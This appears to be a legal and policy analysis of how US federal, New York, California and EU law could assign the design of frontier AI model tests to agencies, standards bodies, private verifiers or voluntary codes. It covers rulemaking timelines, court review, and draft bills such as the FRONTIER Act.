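American legislatures often write a general duty and let an agency supply the technical details. The Environmental Protection Agency, for example, can decide how companies must test industrial chemicals. An AI law built this way would let officials replace an outdated test without a new statute. But companies can challenge an agency's rules in court, and in 2024 the Supreme Court made one kind of challenge easier to win.

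A federal agency usually makes a rule by publishing a proposal, inviting comments, and issuing a final version that gives reasons and answers the significant comments. If a company sues, judges decide what the statute allows the agency to do. They also review, more leniently, whether the agency made a reasoned choice within those limits.

### The end of Chevron deference

In *Chevron v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1984), the Supreme Court told judges to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute, even if they would have read it differently. Federal courts followed this rule, known as *Chevron* deference, for 40 years.

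In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), herring-fishing companies objected to paying for the federal observers on their boats, at an estimated cost of up to $710 a day. The statute let the government require observers but did not clearly specify who paid for them on herring boats. The Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* and held that judges must decide for themselves what a statute means, though they may still find an agency's reading persuasive.

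Congress can still give an agency discretion by writing it into the statute. The statute can let the agency define a term or fill in the details of a scheme, or it can use a flexible word such as "appropriate" or "reasonable" that leaves the agency a range of permissible choices. One of the Court's examples is a nuclear safety law that requires companies to report defects that could create a "substantial safety hazard, as defined by regulations which the Commission shall promulgate". A judge applying that clause checks whether the commission's definition is within its power, not whether it is the best one.

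Even a flexible word like "appropriate" limits what an agency can do. The EPA may regulate toxic emissions from power plants if it finds this "appropriate and necessary". In *Michigan v. EPA* (2015), the Supreme Court rejected the EPA's finding because the agency had refused to consider costs. An agency with the power to require "appropriate" AI tests could therefore choose between a simulated attack and a human uplift study, but it would have to consider their costs.

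### How judges review a technical choice

An agency has to consider the relevant evidence and explain how it led to the decision. In *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), the Supreme Court rejected an agency's decision to drop a rule requiring airbags or automatic seatbelts. The agency had concluded that most car makers would fit belts that drivers could detach, but it had not considered requiring airbags instead.

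The Court was more lenient in *Baltimore Gas & Electric v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1983). The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had assumed, for licensing purposes, that permanently stored nuclear waste would release nothing harmful, and had acknowledged that this was uncertain. The Court upheld the assumption because it thought judges should be at their "most deferential" when an agency makes scientific predictions within its expertise. This reasoning would help an agency that had to use a simulated attack to estimate what a model could do to a real network, provided the agency acknowledged the uncertainty.

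After *Loper Bright*, judges interpret statutes independently but still defer to an agency that is exercising discretion the statute gives it. The Supreme Court confirmed this in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025), a case about a railway in Utah.

An agency can still lose in court if it leaves a comment unanswered. In *Ohio v. EPA* (2024), the Supreme Court suspended an air pollution plan for 23 states because the EPA had probably not explained whether the plan would still make sense if some states dropped out. An agency designing AI tests would run the same risk if it ignored a comment warning that models could recognise its test.

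*FDA v. Wages and White Lion Investments* (2025) concerned the evidence that makers of flavoured e-cigarette liquids had to produce to show that selling them was "appropriate for the protection of the public health". The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) rejected the companies' applications because they had no strong evidence, such as a randomised trial or a long-term study of users, that their flavours helped smokers more than tobacco-flavoured products did. The companies argued that the FDA's earlier guidance had led them to think they did not need such studies. The Court unanimously held that the agency had not changed its position on the science, and sent the case back on a separate point about marketing plans. An AI agency with similar powers could demand strong studies without specifying them in advance, which would improve technical adequacy but reduce legal certainty.

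### How much power Congress can hand over

Under the major questions doctrine, an agency needs clear authorisation from Congress to claim a power of vast economic and political significance. The Supreme Court applied it in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), where the EPA had relied on a little-used provision to push electricity generation away from coal. If a statute expressly lets an agency set test methods for AI models, a rule on those methods would be fairly safe. An agency that used the same authority to keep powerful models off the market would have a much weaker case. A legislature that wants an agency to block releases should grant that power separately and explicitly.

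When Congress leaves test design to an agency, it must give the agency an "intelligible principle" to follow. The Supreme Court has struck down statutes for lacking one in only one year, 1935. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), it upheld by 6 votes to 3 a scheme under which the Federal Communications Commission collects money from telecoms companies to subsidise phone and internet services. Congress had set no maximum amount, but the money had to be "sufficient" for the purpose, and the majority read that word as setting both a minimum and a maximum. Three justices would have required more from Congress, so a careful drafter would list the factors that the agency must weigh.

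### One duty, with and without an agency

A legislature could write simply:

> Before releasing a frontier model, the developer shall conduct adequate evaluations of catastrophic risk.

Suppose a developer gives its model a multiple-choice quiz on virology, then releases the model, and the attorney general sues. The word "adequate" is as flexible as "appropriate", but the statute gives no agency the power to define it, so the judge has to. If the Commerce Department publishes its own definition, the judge may find it persuasive but does not have to follow it.

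Each side then calls experts on testing, and a judge who may never have seen a model evaluation decides between them. The developer also argues that it had no fair notice of what the law required. In *FCC v. Fox Television Stations* (2012), the Supreme Court set aside findings against broadcasters for lack of fair notice. The argument is weak for a developer that used only a quiz, but stronger for one that ran a respectable study with too few volunteers. If the attorney general wins, the judgment covers a method the developer used perhaps two years earlier, and a court elsewhere in the country can still reach a different conclusion.

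A legislature can instead name an agency and describe its powers. The following clause is invented, but it borrows two features from the Toxic Substances Control Act, which requires the EPA to consider the cost of chemical tests and the availability of people to run them, and to review its testing standards every 12 months.

> (1) The Secretary of Commerce shall by regulation set the methods that developers use to evaluate frontier models for catastrophic risk, including the number of attempts, the tools and computing power available to the model, and the version tested. (2) In choosing methods, the Secretary shall weigh how well each one predicts harm outside the test, how easily a developer could train a model to defeat it, its cost, and the supply of qualified testers. (3) The Secretary shall review the methods every 12 months and may, by published order, suspend a method for up to 180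 days on evidence that it no longer measures the risk. (4) Where no method is in force, the developer shall use the best method available and publish its reasons.

Suppose the Secretary requires a test in which a version of the model that does not refuse makes 59 attempts at a simulated network attack. A developer sues before the rule takes effect.

The judge first checks whether the Secretary invited comments and answered them. The developer then argues that the statute does not let the government dictate which version to test. The judge decides this independently, as Loper Bright requires, and rules against the developer because the clause mentions "the version tested". The developer would have had a better argument if the statute had covered only "evaluation procedures".

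The developer's constitutional arguments are also weak. The factors in paragraph (2) provide an intelligible principle, and Congress has clearly authorised rules on test methods. The major questions doctrine would matter if the rule also banned any model that succeeded once, because the clause does not authorise the agency to ban releases.

A judge would probably accept the choice of 59 attempts, the number that a 5% limit requires at 95% confidence, but only if the Secretary had explained why 5% was the right limit. The developer could challenge the test more effectively by pointing out that the simulated network has no security staff. If the Secretary had never answered that comment, the judge could send the rule back to the agency.

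If the government lost, paragraph (4) would keep a testing duty in force while the Secretary tried again. Without it, developers would have no duty to test. Even if the government won, other companies could sue later. Under *Corner Post v. Board of Governors* (2024), a company has six years to challenge a federal rule from the date the rule injures it, so a developer founded in 2035 could challenge a rule made in 2028.

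The clause gives developers far more legal certainty than the duty alone. Whether it is technically adequate depends on the Secretary, who could set an easy test and defend it in court with a competent explanation.

### CAISI's limited powers

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST in the Commerce Department, already tests advanced models for the federal government. It began in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, and companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic have given it access to models under voluntary agreements. Its nonbinding guidance can influence what companies do, but no statute lets it make rules, order a test, fine a developer or stop a release.

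In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It would have given CAISI statutory authorisation and funding, according to American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*. CAISI would also have certified the private organisations that audit developers, Cybersecurity Dive reported. This would have given it power over the auditors, but it would not have chosen each developer's tests.

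The same month, an executive order set up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Mitchell reported in *Lawmakers Introduce Draft of Bill Preempting Some State AI Regulations* that President Trump had asked some companies to give the government 30 days to review their models before release. Companies can decline without breaking the law. A president needs authority from the Constitution or a statute to impose duties on private companies. Any later president can also revoke the order.

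The American AI Security Act, another federal proposal, would combine Commerce Department rules with 30-day reviews by the National Security Agency (NSA). The NSA could design its tests using classified knowledge of real cyberattacks, which few outside evaluators have. But developers could not comment on a secret test, and might not learn why their model did badly. A statute that relies on such reviews needs to specify what officials may do after a bad result, and how a developer can contest it.

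### What the FRONTIER Act leaves to whom

In July, Obernolte and Trahan replaced their draft with a narrower bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). It would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, appointed by the Secretary of Commerce, instead of relying on CAISI. The Under Secretary would have to issue minimum requirements for developers' frontier AI frameworks within 180 days of enactment, and would then review them at least once a year. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office calls this rulemaking power "narrow".

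It is unclear whether the Under Secretary could require a particular test. The regulations must cover everything a framework has to include, such as how the developer assesses whether a model has a dangerous capability. A rule requiring every framework to state the number of attempts, the tools and the computing budget would easily fall within that authority. A rule fixing a pass mark would be harder to defend, because the bill refers to the thresholds "utilized by such developer". After Loper Bright, judges would settle that question without deferring to the Under Secretary, and the word "narrow" in the sponsors' summary would help the developer's case.

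For the largest developers, the bill leaves most of the test design to licensed private verifiers. Each verifier would propose its own benchmarks and methods, and the Under Secretary would approve the plan or refuse a licence. The Under Secretary would also write minimum requirements for the verifiers' assessments, which is the clearest way the bill could lead to a federal testing standard.

The Under Secretary may raise the computing threshold of 10²⁶ operations but not lower it, although the bill requires the threshold to cover the models that present catastrophic risk. If better training methods let a model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations match today's most capable ones, only Congress could bring it under the Act.

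The bill's strongest power would go to the Secretary of Commerce, who could issue an emergency order suspending a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". A provisional order would last up to 45 days. A final order would last 90 days and be renewable, and a judge could set it aside if it was arbitrary or contrary to law. Before making the finding for a final order, the Secretary would have to apply any methods the Secretary had published for judging such risks. But the bill does not require the Secretary to publish any, and a Secretary who wanted more discretion would have a reason not to. Developers could not then check their models in advance against the test that might lead to their suspension. A better clause would require the Secretary to publish methods by a fixed date, with an exception for dangers those methods do not cover.

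The new office would also have few resources. The forum post *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office* points out that the June draft authorised $100 million a year for three years and let the government pay technical experts above the normal federal scale. The July bill does neither. It lets the Under Secretary charge developers fees, but only to cover the cost of running a register. An office without experts would struggle to write good testing rules or to answer detailed comments from companies that employ many of the leading researchers.

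### The bill and state testing rules

The July bill would stop states from enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on developers in three areas, one of which is disclosing test results, methods and benchmarks. "New" could mean obligations that a state adopts after the federal law, which would leave SB 53 enforceable, or any obligations that go beyond the federal ones. Trahan's office listed SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as the kind of law the clause was aimed at. The bill gives no agency the power to decide which meaning applies, so the courts would decide.

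The clause would also take effect on enactment, while developers would have a year or more to publish a federal framework. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a commentary on the bill, warns that the federal scheme "might not survive review" after it has displaced the state laws. A drafter could deal with both problems by displacing a state duty only while an equivalent federal duty is in force.

Trahan's outline of 19 November would keep state laws that are more protective than the federal one, an approach called floor preemption, so somebody would have to compare each state law with the federal law. Suppose a federal rule requires 59 attempts at one simulated attack, while a state requires 20 attempts at each of three different attacks. Neither is clearly more protective. Broadband Breakfast reported in late November that Trahan had not released the full text, and it lists who would decide as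 an open question. Congress could let the Under Secretary decide, with criteria and a deadline. Otherwise courts would have to decide each dispute from scratch.

The autumn copy of LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* lists the bill as still in committee, and it lapses when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Democrats will then control both chambers. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), citing Politico, reports that Trahan may go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to her changes. The new version would also require disclosure and audits when AI systems help to build new models with little human involvement.

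### New York's office

DIGIT, an office in New York's Department of Financial Services, can already make rules for developers. Loper Bright does not govern those rules, because the Supreme Court was interpreting the federal Administrative Procedure Act, which applies to federal agencies. Under state law, New York's judges usually give weight to an agency's reading of a term that calls for specialist knowledge, but interpret ordinary statutory language themselves.

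New York also has its own test for whether an agency has exceeded its authority. In *Boreali v. Axelrod* (1987), the state's highest court struck down a health council's restrictions on indoor smoking. The court considered whether the council had filled in details or made policy from scratch, whether legislators had tried and failed to agree on the subject, and whether the decision needed special expertise.

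DIGIT could probably require frameworks to state how many attempts testers make and what tools they give the model, because the Act already requires developers to describe their methods "in detail". A rule that every large developer must run a human uplift study would be much riskier legally. The legislature replaced a text that required a testing procedure with one that does not, so a developer would argue that DIGIT was restoring by regulation what legislators had removed. DIGIT could reply that judging tests requires expertise, but the legislative history would weaken its case.

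The department's cybersecurity regulation already requires banks and insurers to have qualified people attack their computer systems at least once a year to find weaknesses, but lets them choose the techniques. DIGIT could copy the fixed interval and the requirement for qualified testers if it could tie both to the framework the Act requires.

### How long rulemaking takes

The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, has measured how long they take to issue rules. New York's cybersecurity regulation shows that a state agency can be faster.

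| Rule or rules | Time taken |
|---|---|
| 16 federal rules that GAO studied in 2009 | About 4 years on average; from 1 to nearly 14 |
| Federal workplace safety standards, 1981–2010 | More than 7 years on average; from 15 months to 19 years |
| New York's cybersecurity regulation, September 2016 to March 2017 | Under 6 months |
| Its main amendment, November 2022 to November 2023 | About 12 months |
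| Deadline in the FRONTIER Act | 180 days |

If Congress passed the FRONTIER Act on 1 March 2027, the framework rules would be due on 28 August 2027. If they took four years, GAO's average for a rulemaking, they would arrive in 2031. Agencies often miss statutory deadlines, and a court that finds a delay unlawful usually sets a new date. Each later revision would need another round of proposal and comment. FrontierMath Tier 4 saturated in 14 months, so an agency could keep up with a benchmark like it if each round took 180 days, but not if each took four years.

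A change of government can also end the process, though a statutory duty with a set date is harder to abandon. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed requiring developers of the largest models to report their test results regularly, including red-teaming results. It had not issued a final rule by January 2025, when Trump revoked the executive order behind the proposal.

Congress has already faced this problem with chemicals. Under the original Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, the EPA generally needed a full rule to make a company test a chemical. The agency first had to show that the chemical might pose an unreasonable risk, or that companies made it in large quantities and exposure was substantial. That was hard without test results, and by 2005 the EPA had required tests for fewer than 200 of the 62,000 chemicals on the market when it began its reviews in 1979. In 2016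 Congress let the EPA require tests by order, without a rule.

Orders are quicker, but a court can set them aside. In *Vinyl Institute v. EPA* (2024), a federal appeals court threw out an order to test whether an industrial solvent harmed birds' reproduction, because the agency had relied on evidence that was not in the public record. An AI agency with the same power would need to publish enough of its evidence to justify each test, which is difficult when the evidence describes how a model helped someone make a weapon. The law could let the judge and the developer's lawyers see that part of the record in private.

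## What happens when the law leaves test design to standards bodies or private verifiers?

Legislatures can also leave the details of test design to organisations outside government. European product laws set broad safety duties, and private standards bodies write the specifications that show how to meet them. California is trying a looser arrangement, in which a state agency will approve private organisations that assess AI systems with methods they propose.

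### The European route

CEN and CENELEC are private associations of national standards bodies, such as Germany's DIN. Their standards for toys, lifts and medical devices have supported EU safety laws for decades, and the AI Act uses the same procedure:

1. The European Commission sends the two bodies a formal request that lists the standards it wants and sets a deadline. They can decline.
2. A technical committee writes the drafts. For AI this is Joint Technical Committee 21 (JTC 21), which draws most of its experts from the national bodies.
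3. The national bodies collect comments on each draft and vote on it, in a stage called the enquiry. A second vote on the final text normally follows.
4. CEN and CENELEC publish the standard, and the Commission checks whether it accurately reflects the Act, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*.
5. If it does, the Commission publishes a reference to the standard, though not its text, in the EU's Official Journal.

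Regulators must then presume that a company following the standard meets the legal requirements the standard covers. They can rebut this presumption of conformity by showing that a product falls short. A company that does not follow the standard must prove compliance another way.

The presumption of conformity covers only what the standard covers. Suppose a harmonised standard for general-purpose models required 59 attempts at a simulated network attack. A developer that ran them would be presumed to comply on cyberattack testing but not on biological testing. If the developer had followed the standard exactly and the AI Office later decided that the standard's computing budget was too small to show what the model could do, the Office would have to prove it. A member state could also object to the standard itself, and the Commission could then withdraw the reference to it.

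Under Article 41 of the AI Act, the Commission can write "common specifications" itself if CEN and CENELEC refuse a request for standards, miss the deadline or deliver inadequate ones. These specifications carry the same presumption of conformity as harmonised standards, and a company that departs from them has to show that its own solution is at least equivalent.

### Late standards and postponed duties

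In May 2023, a year before the Act became law, the European Commission asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write standards for high-risk AI systems, such as software used in hiring or law enforcement. The standards were due by 30 April 2025, 15 months before the duties on those systems were to begin, but the two bodies missed the deadline.

In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC adopted a shortcut that they called exceptional and temporary, according to their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). If a draft passes the enquiry, they can skip the second vote and leave any comments for the next version. A draft with known faults could therefore become a harmonised standard before anyone corrected it, unless the Commission noticed the faults in its own check.

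The first standard to complete the process was EN 18286, on quality management. CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026, and its reference appeared in the Official Journal on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026). They apparently did not skip the formal vote, because iTeh Standards' catalogue entry *Artificial intelligence* records that one closed in June.

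CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) explains that the standard mainly supports Article 17 of the Act. Article 17 requires providers, among other things, to have written procedures for testing their systems. The standard can therefore help a regulator check that a company has a testing process, but a company with an orderly process could still run a poor test.

The other standards are far behind. A draft on record-keeping was due out for comment in February 2025 but went out in late May 2026, according to iTeh Standards' *prEN 18229-1*. The cybersecurity draft went out more than eight months late, according to the dates in iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282*. The draft most relevant to testing, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), also went out for comment in May 2026. It matters most because the Act makes testing part of risk management for high-risk systems. Luxembourg's standards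 portal, Portail Qualité, lists 35 JTC 21 documents still in development and 18 published, some of which are only technical reports. In December 2026, EN 18286 was known to have a reference in the Official Journal, but these three standards were not.

The European Union's Digital Omnibus, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. It took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the rules were due to start. Its recitals cite the late standards and delays in setting up national authorities as reasons.

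The new dates leave companies little time. The catalogue lists the record-keeping standard for publication on 30 May 2027. If the Commission takes 94 days to reference it, as it did with EN 18286, companies will be able to rely on the presumption of conformity from 1 September 2027, three months before the duties begin.

The Commission had first proposed that the high-risk duties begin a transition period after standards or common specifications became available, or on a backstop date at the latest, according to Leaseurope, a leasing industry association. This would have spared companies from complying without guidance. But people who write standards often work for companies that the standards will affect, so some of them would have had a reason to work slowly. Fixed dates remove that incentive, although companies may again reach the deadline without standards and ask for more time.

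The duties never formally depended on the standards, since a company can show compliance without them, but the missing standards helped delay the law by at least 16 months. The Commission could have turned to common specifications when CEN and CENELEC missed their deadline, but the Omnibus lists those among the materials that were also late. Common specifications can serve as a fallback only if someone starts drafting them before the standards are late.

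Some manufacturers will need to apply more than EN 18286 before they can assess their own products. Certain product laws allow self-assessment if a company has applied harmonised standards. Under the Omnibus, a toy maker that builds a high-risk AI system into a toy can use that option only if it has applied standards or common specifications covering all the requirements for the system itself, such as risk management and accuracy. EN 18286 covers Article 17, which is not among those requirements, so the toy maker would need an outside assessor until the other standards are available.

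### No standard yet for the largest models

Article 40 also allows harmonised standards for general-purpose models, but the European Commission's revised request concerned high-risk systems. The Omnibus requires the Commission to request further standards "without undue delay", but those concern high-risk systems in products that other EU laws already cover. No harmonised standard for evaluating general-purpose models existed in December 2026, so developers rely on the Code of Practice in the meantime. The Omnibus confirms that codes do not give a presumption of conformity, which contradicts CSET's description of the Code. It also removes the Commission's power to approve the Code by implementing act.

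The joint AI committee of ISO and IEC, the international standards bodies, has been working on a series about testing AI, ISO/IEC 42119, with parts on red-teaming and on judging the quality of systems that generate text. A standard on how to organise red-teaming would help an inspector see whether a company had planned its work properly, but it would not establish how many hours or how much computing power a team needs to find out whether a model can help make a nerve agent.

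### Who can read the standards, and who writes them

Standards bodies fund part of their work by selling copies of their standards. An online shop sells EN 18286, for example, while anyone can read the AI Act for free. A researcher who doubts that a standard's test is adequate, or a person harmed by a product that passed the test, may therefore have to pay to read the standard.

Two nonprofit groups, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, asked the European Commission for copies of four harmonised standards, three on toys and one on a test for nickel in products that touch the skin. The Commission refused, partly because the texts were under copyright. In *Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know v Commission* (2024), the EU's Court of Justice annulled the refusal. It held that harmonised standards are part of EU law because of their legal effects, so an overriding public interest required the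 Commission to disclose them.

The judgment helps people who ask the Commission for a standard, but it did not require free publication or decide whether the copyright in the standards is valid. A legislature that wants public scrutiny of AI tests could refer only to standards that are free to read, and pay the standards bodies for lost sales.

Cigarette testing is an earlier example of how standards can go wrong. EU law limits the tar and nicotine in cigarette smoke and refers to ISO methods for measuring them, in which a machine smokes the cigarette. Stella Bialous and Derek Yach found in a 2001 *Tobacco Control* paper that the tobacco industry had led the development of these methods. Many filters have tiny holes that let in air and dilute the smoke. The machine leaves the holes open, but smokers partly cover them with their lips and fingers. A Dutch anti-smoking foundation argued that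 the method understated what people inhale. In *Stichting Rookpreventie Jeugd* (2022), the Court of Justice upheld the law, but held that standards not published in the Official Journal generally do not bind the public.

A similar problem could arise with AI because most of the people who know how to draw out a model's abilities work for the companies that would have to comply. Drafting takes years of meetings, which standards bodies usually don't pay people to attend, and a large developer can more easily spare an engineer than a university or charity can. Without writing a dishonest test, the companies could still favour a cheap one or resist a rule about computing budgets.

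EU law offers some protection, because national standards bodies cast the votes and must encourage consumer groups and small firms to take part. ANEC, which represents consumers in standards work, contributed to EN 18286 from the start, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026). But critics have doubted that this is enough. The European Ombudsman, who oversees EU institutions, examined a complaint about the openness of AI standard-setting, including the range of experts on JTC 21. Consumer groups also have no vote, so a consumer expert who objects to a weak test still has to persuade national delegations.

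### Limits in American law

The US Constitution limits the regulatory power that a law can give private bodies. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let large coal producers and a majority of miners set wages and hours for everyone else in their district. The Court objected to letting private companies regulate their competitors. A statute that let the three largest AI developers write a binding test for other developers could face the same objection.

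A private body may still help if a public agency keeps control. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research*, a 2025 case about telecoms subsidies, the US Supreme Court let the Federal Communications Commission use a private company to estimate how much money to collect, because the commission made the final decision.

The Horseracing Integrity and Safety Act of 2020 is a closer parallel to AI testing because it let a private authority write national rules on testing horses for drugs. A federal appeals court struck down that power in 2022 because the Federal Trade Commission could do little more than check whether the rules were consistent with the statute. Congress then let the commission change the rules itself, and in 2024 the same court accepted the rule-making part of the law. The FRONTIER Act's private verifiers would be similarly safe from this kind of challenge, because a federal official would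 approve each verifier's methods and could write minimum requirements.

Private standards are harder to update once they are part of a federal regulation. An agency can make a private standard binding by referring to it in a regulation, but the reference covers only the edition that the agency names. If a standards body replaces a saturated benchmark, companies must keep using the old one until the agency amends its rule. This prevents private organisations from changing federal law without public comment, but it also loses much of the speed that makes private standards attractive. An agency could instead require a sound test in its regulation and name the particular benchmark in guidance.

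Public.Resource.Org also won a dispute over access to standards in the United States. In 2023, a federal appeals court held that it could post, free of charge and for noncommercial purposes, standards that governments had incorporated into law.

### California's private verifiers

SB 53 relies less on standards than the EU does. A large developer only has to describe how its framework incorporates them. It gains no presumption of compliance by following a standard and faces no particular burden if it doesn't. A developer that wrote "we reviewed the ISO work on red-teaming and use our own method instead" would probably satisfy this part of the law.

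Two laws signed on 9 September 2026 add private assessors. SB 813 creates a voluntary scheme for "independent verification organisations", and AB 1405 regulates AI auditors. The office of Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote SB 813, links it to the Working Group's call for independent evaluation, which SB 53 had mostly left out.

The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) described an early version of the bill as giving civil immunity for harm caused by a model that a private body had certified. Another version, recorded in the bill history in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), gave certified developers a rebuttable presumption that they had exercised reasonable care. By mid-2026 the bill would have set up a state commission to write minimum and advanced standards for AI assessments, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, but legislators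 dropped the commission as well.

The final text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) requires the state's Government Operations Agency to publish criteria for verifiers by 1 January 2028. An applicant must submit its qualifications and the benchmarks, metrics and methods it proposes to use. The agency then considers whether the applicant has the expertise to assess risks and is independent of the companies it assesses. A company may pay its verifier a market rate, but the fee may not depend on the result.

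The state therefore approves the organisation rather than a particular test or model. The agency must consult working groups that include engineers from competing AI companies and AI safety experts, but the law does not set how many of each. The agency must also consider applicants' competence "with respect to an AI system or model in operation", so it is unclear how far the scheme is meant to cover tests before release.

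SB 813 does not require developers to hire a verifier. Failing to meet one of its standards does not by itself create liability, and in a lawsuit a completed audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action". Early versions protected certified developers from lawsuits. Removing that protection was a major change and probably a sensible one, because it would have given developers a strong reason to pick the most lenient verifier, and verifiers a reason to be lenient to win their business. But without it, developers have much less reason to hire any verifier, though a good report might still help them win customers or defend themselves in court.

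A presumption would do less damage if the state chose the verifier for each assessment, or if every verifier had to run the same few core tests. SB 813 requires neither, and its main check on verifiers is the agency's power to suspend or remove them, for instance for conflicts of interest or failure to follow appropriate standards.

### California's registered auditors

From 2029, only auditors registered with California may carry out a "covered AI audit", which assesses the controls a company needs to comply with state law, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). An audit of whether a developer followed its SB 53 framework would probably count. Unlike the Illinois law, AB 1405 does not itself require any company to have an audit.

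The reporting rules in AB 1405 are useful. An auditor must tell the company what the audit did not assess and where it lacked evidence or access. An auditor who could test only the public version of a model would have to record that. The auditor must also keep the evidence for ten years. Nothing in SB 53 comes as close to the lost replication clause of SB 1047. However, the report goes to the company, and AB 1405 does not require anyone to publish it.

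Some protections became weaker during drafting. An earlier version required auditors to describe their methods in enough detail for a third party to judge them. The final law requires auditors to cite the standards they use and give the basis for any claims about their accuracy. The earlier version also barred auditors from taking a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it, while the final law bars this only during the audit. Licensed accountants can instead follow their own profession's rules on reports, independence and competence.

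The law requires audits to follow "widely recognized industry standards appropriate to the system or model", to the extent that such standards exist. Standards exist for auditing how a company stores records, but an auditor could argue that none exists for auditing whether a model could carry out a cyberattack, and use its own judgement. The quality of the audit would then depend on the auditor's skill, as it would under SB 813.

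Justine Gluck, a policy analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, told MLex (2026) that the two laws were a first step towards audit requirements. If California later requires audits of the largest developers, it will already have a register of auditors and a way to recognise the more expert ones, but still no standard for the tests.

### Speed, expertise and updating

The table compares these routes with agency rules, using the dates above and the figures on rule-making from the previous section.

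| Route | Who chooses the test | Time taken or allowed | How the test changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU harmonised standards | Experts and national bodies, with a Commission check | 41 months from the first request to the first reference | New edition, then a new reference |
| Federal agency rule | Officials, after public comment | About 4 years on average in GAO's 2009 study | New rule |
| New York's cybersecurity regulation | Each company, within the agency's rules | Under 6 months; 12 for the main amendment | The company can change its methods |
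| SB 813 | Each verifier | Criteria due within 16 months of signing | The verifier changes its methods and reports this every year |

These times cover different kinds of work. A rule that leaves the methods to each company, like New York's, is much quicker to write than a test, and JTC 21 took on dozens of documents at once in a new field. Still, the European case does not support the idea that private bodies draft faster than agencies. The European work took 41 months, close to the federal average, and produced a standard on management rather than on a method of testing.

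A private verifier that learns a benchmark has saturated can replace it the same week, while a standards committee or an agency has to start a new round of drafting. But two verifiers may test the same model differently, and one may pass it while the other does not. Outsiders could not easily tell which was right, because SB 813 requires only yearly summaries of verifiers' methods and allows redactions.

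Standards bodies and verifiers can recruit specialists whom a government office would struggle to hire, but an agency has a clearer duty to the public, since it must answer significant comments and a court can review its reasons. CEN and CENELEC also consult the public, but a commenter whose objection they reject has no comparable right to challenge the standard in court. The main public safeguard in the European system is therefore the Commission's check before it publishes a reference to the standard. To check a test of dangerous abilities, the Commission would need people who could tell when the tools or computing budget were too weak. The Omnibus urges it to give the AI Office enough staff with that kind of expertise.

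## Can the details of testing sit in documents that do not bind?

Guidance is an official document that explains how to comply but is not binding. A regulator can publish it without waiting for a legislature or a standards committee, and can include technical detail that legislators would not want to vote on. In theory a company can ignore guidance, but in practice regulators, courts and the companies themselves can give it a good deal of force.

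### What a signature on the EU Code is worth

The EU Code of Practice is voluntary under Article 56 of the AI Act. A provider can rely on it to show that it meets its testing duties, but the Code states that following it is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance. The AI Office could therefore find that a signatory had kept every commitment and still failed to meet its testing duties, although the Office would have to explain why measures it had accepted as adequate fell short in that case.

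Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), signatories benefit because the Commission will concentrate on whether they keep to the Code, and may reduce a fine because of commitments they have carried out. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €50 billion, the maximum is €1.5 billion, so a 10% reduction could save it €150 million.

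Some 26 companies were among the first to sign the code, according to Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025). The European Commission listed 28 signatories in April 2026. By September, its page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) listed 21, plus xAI, which signed only the safety and security chapter. Eight lesser-known names had gone and one had appeared. Signatories may withdraw at any time, but the list does not show whether these eight withdrew or the Commission removed them.

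The total number of signatories is a poor measure of uptake, since the safety chapter matters only to the few companies with the largest models. Most of those companies have signed, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*.

| Position in September 2026 | Companies | How a company shows that its testing complies |
|---|---|---|
| Signed the whole Code | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and 15 others | By following the Code |
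| Signed the safety chapter only | xAI | By following that chapter; it needs other evidence on transparency and copyright |
| Not on the list | Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek, among others | By reporting its own measures and explaining how they meet the Act |

Meta's chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, cited "legal uncertainties" and said the Code's measures "go far beyond the scope of the AI Act", ITPro reported. He had a point about the detail, since Article 55 does not mention 20 business days or five random samples. But Meta has the same duty under Article 55 whether or not it signs, and without signing it has no agreed way to show that it has met that duty.

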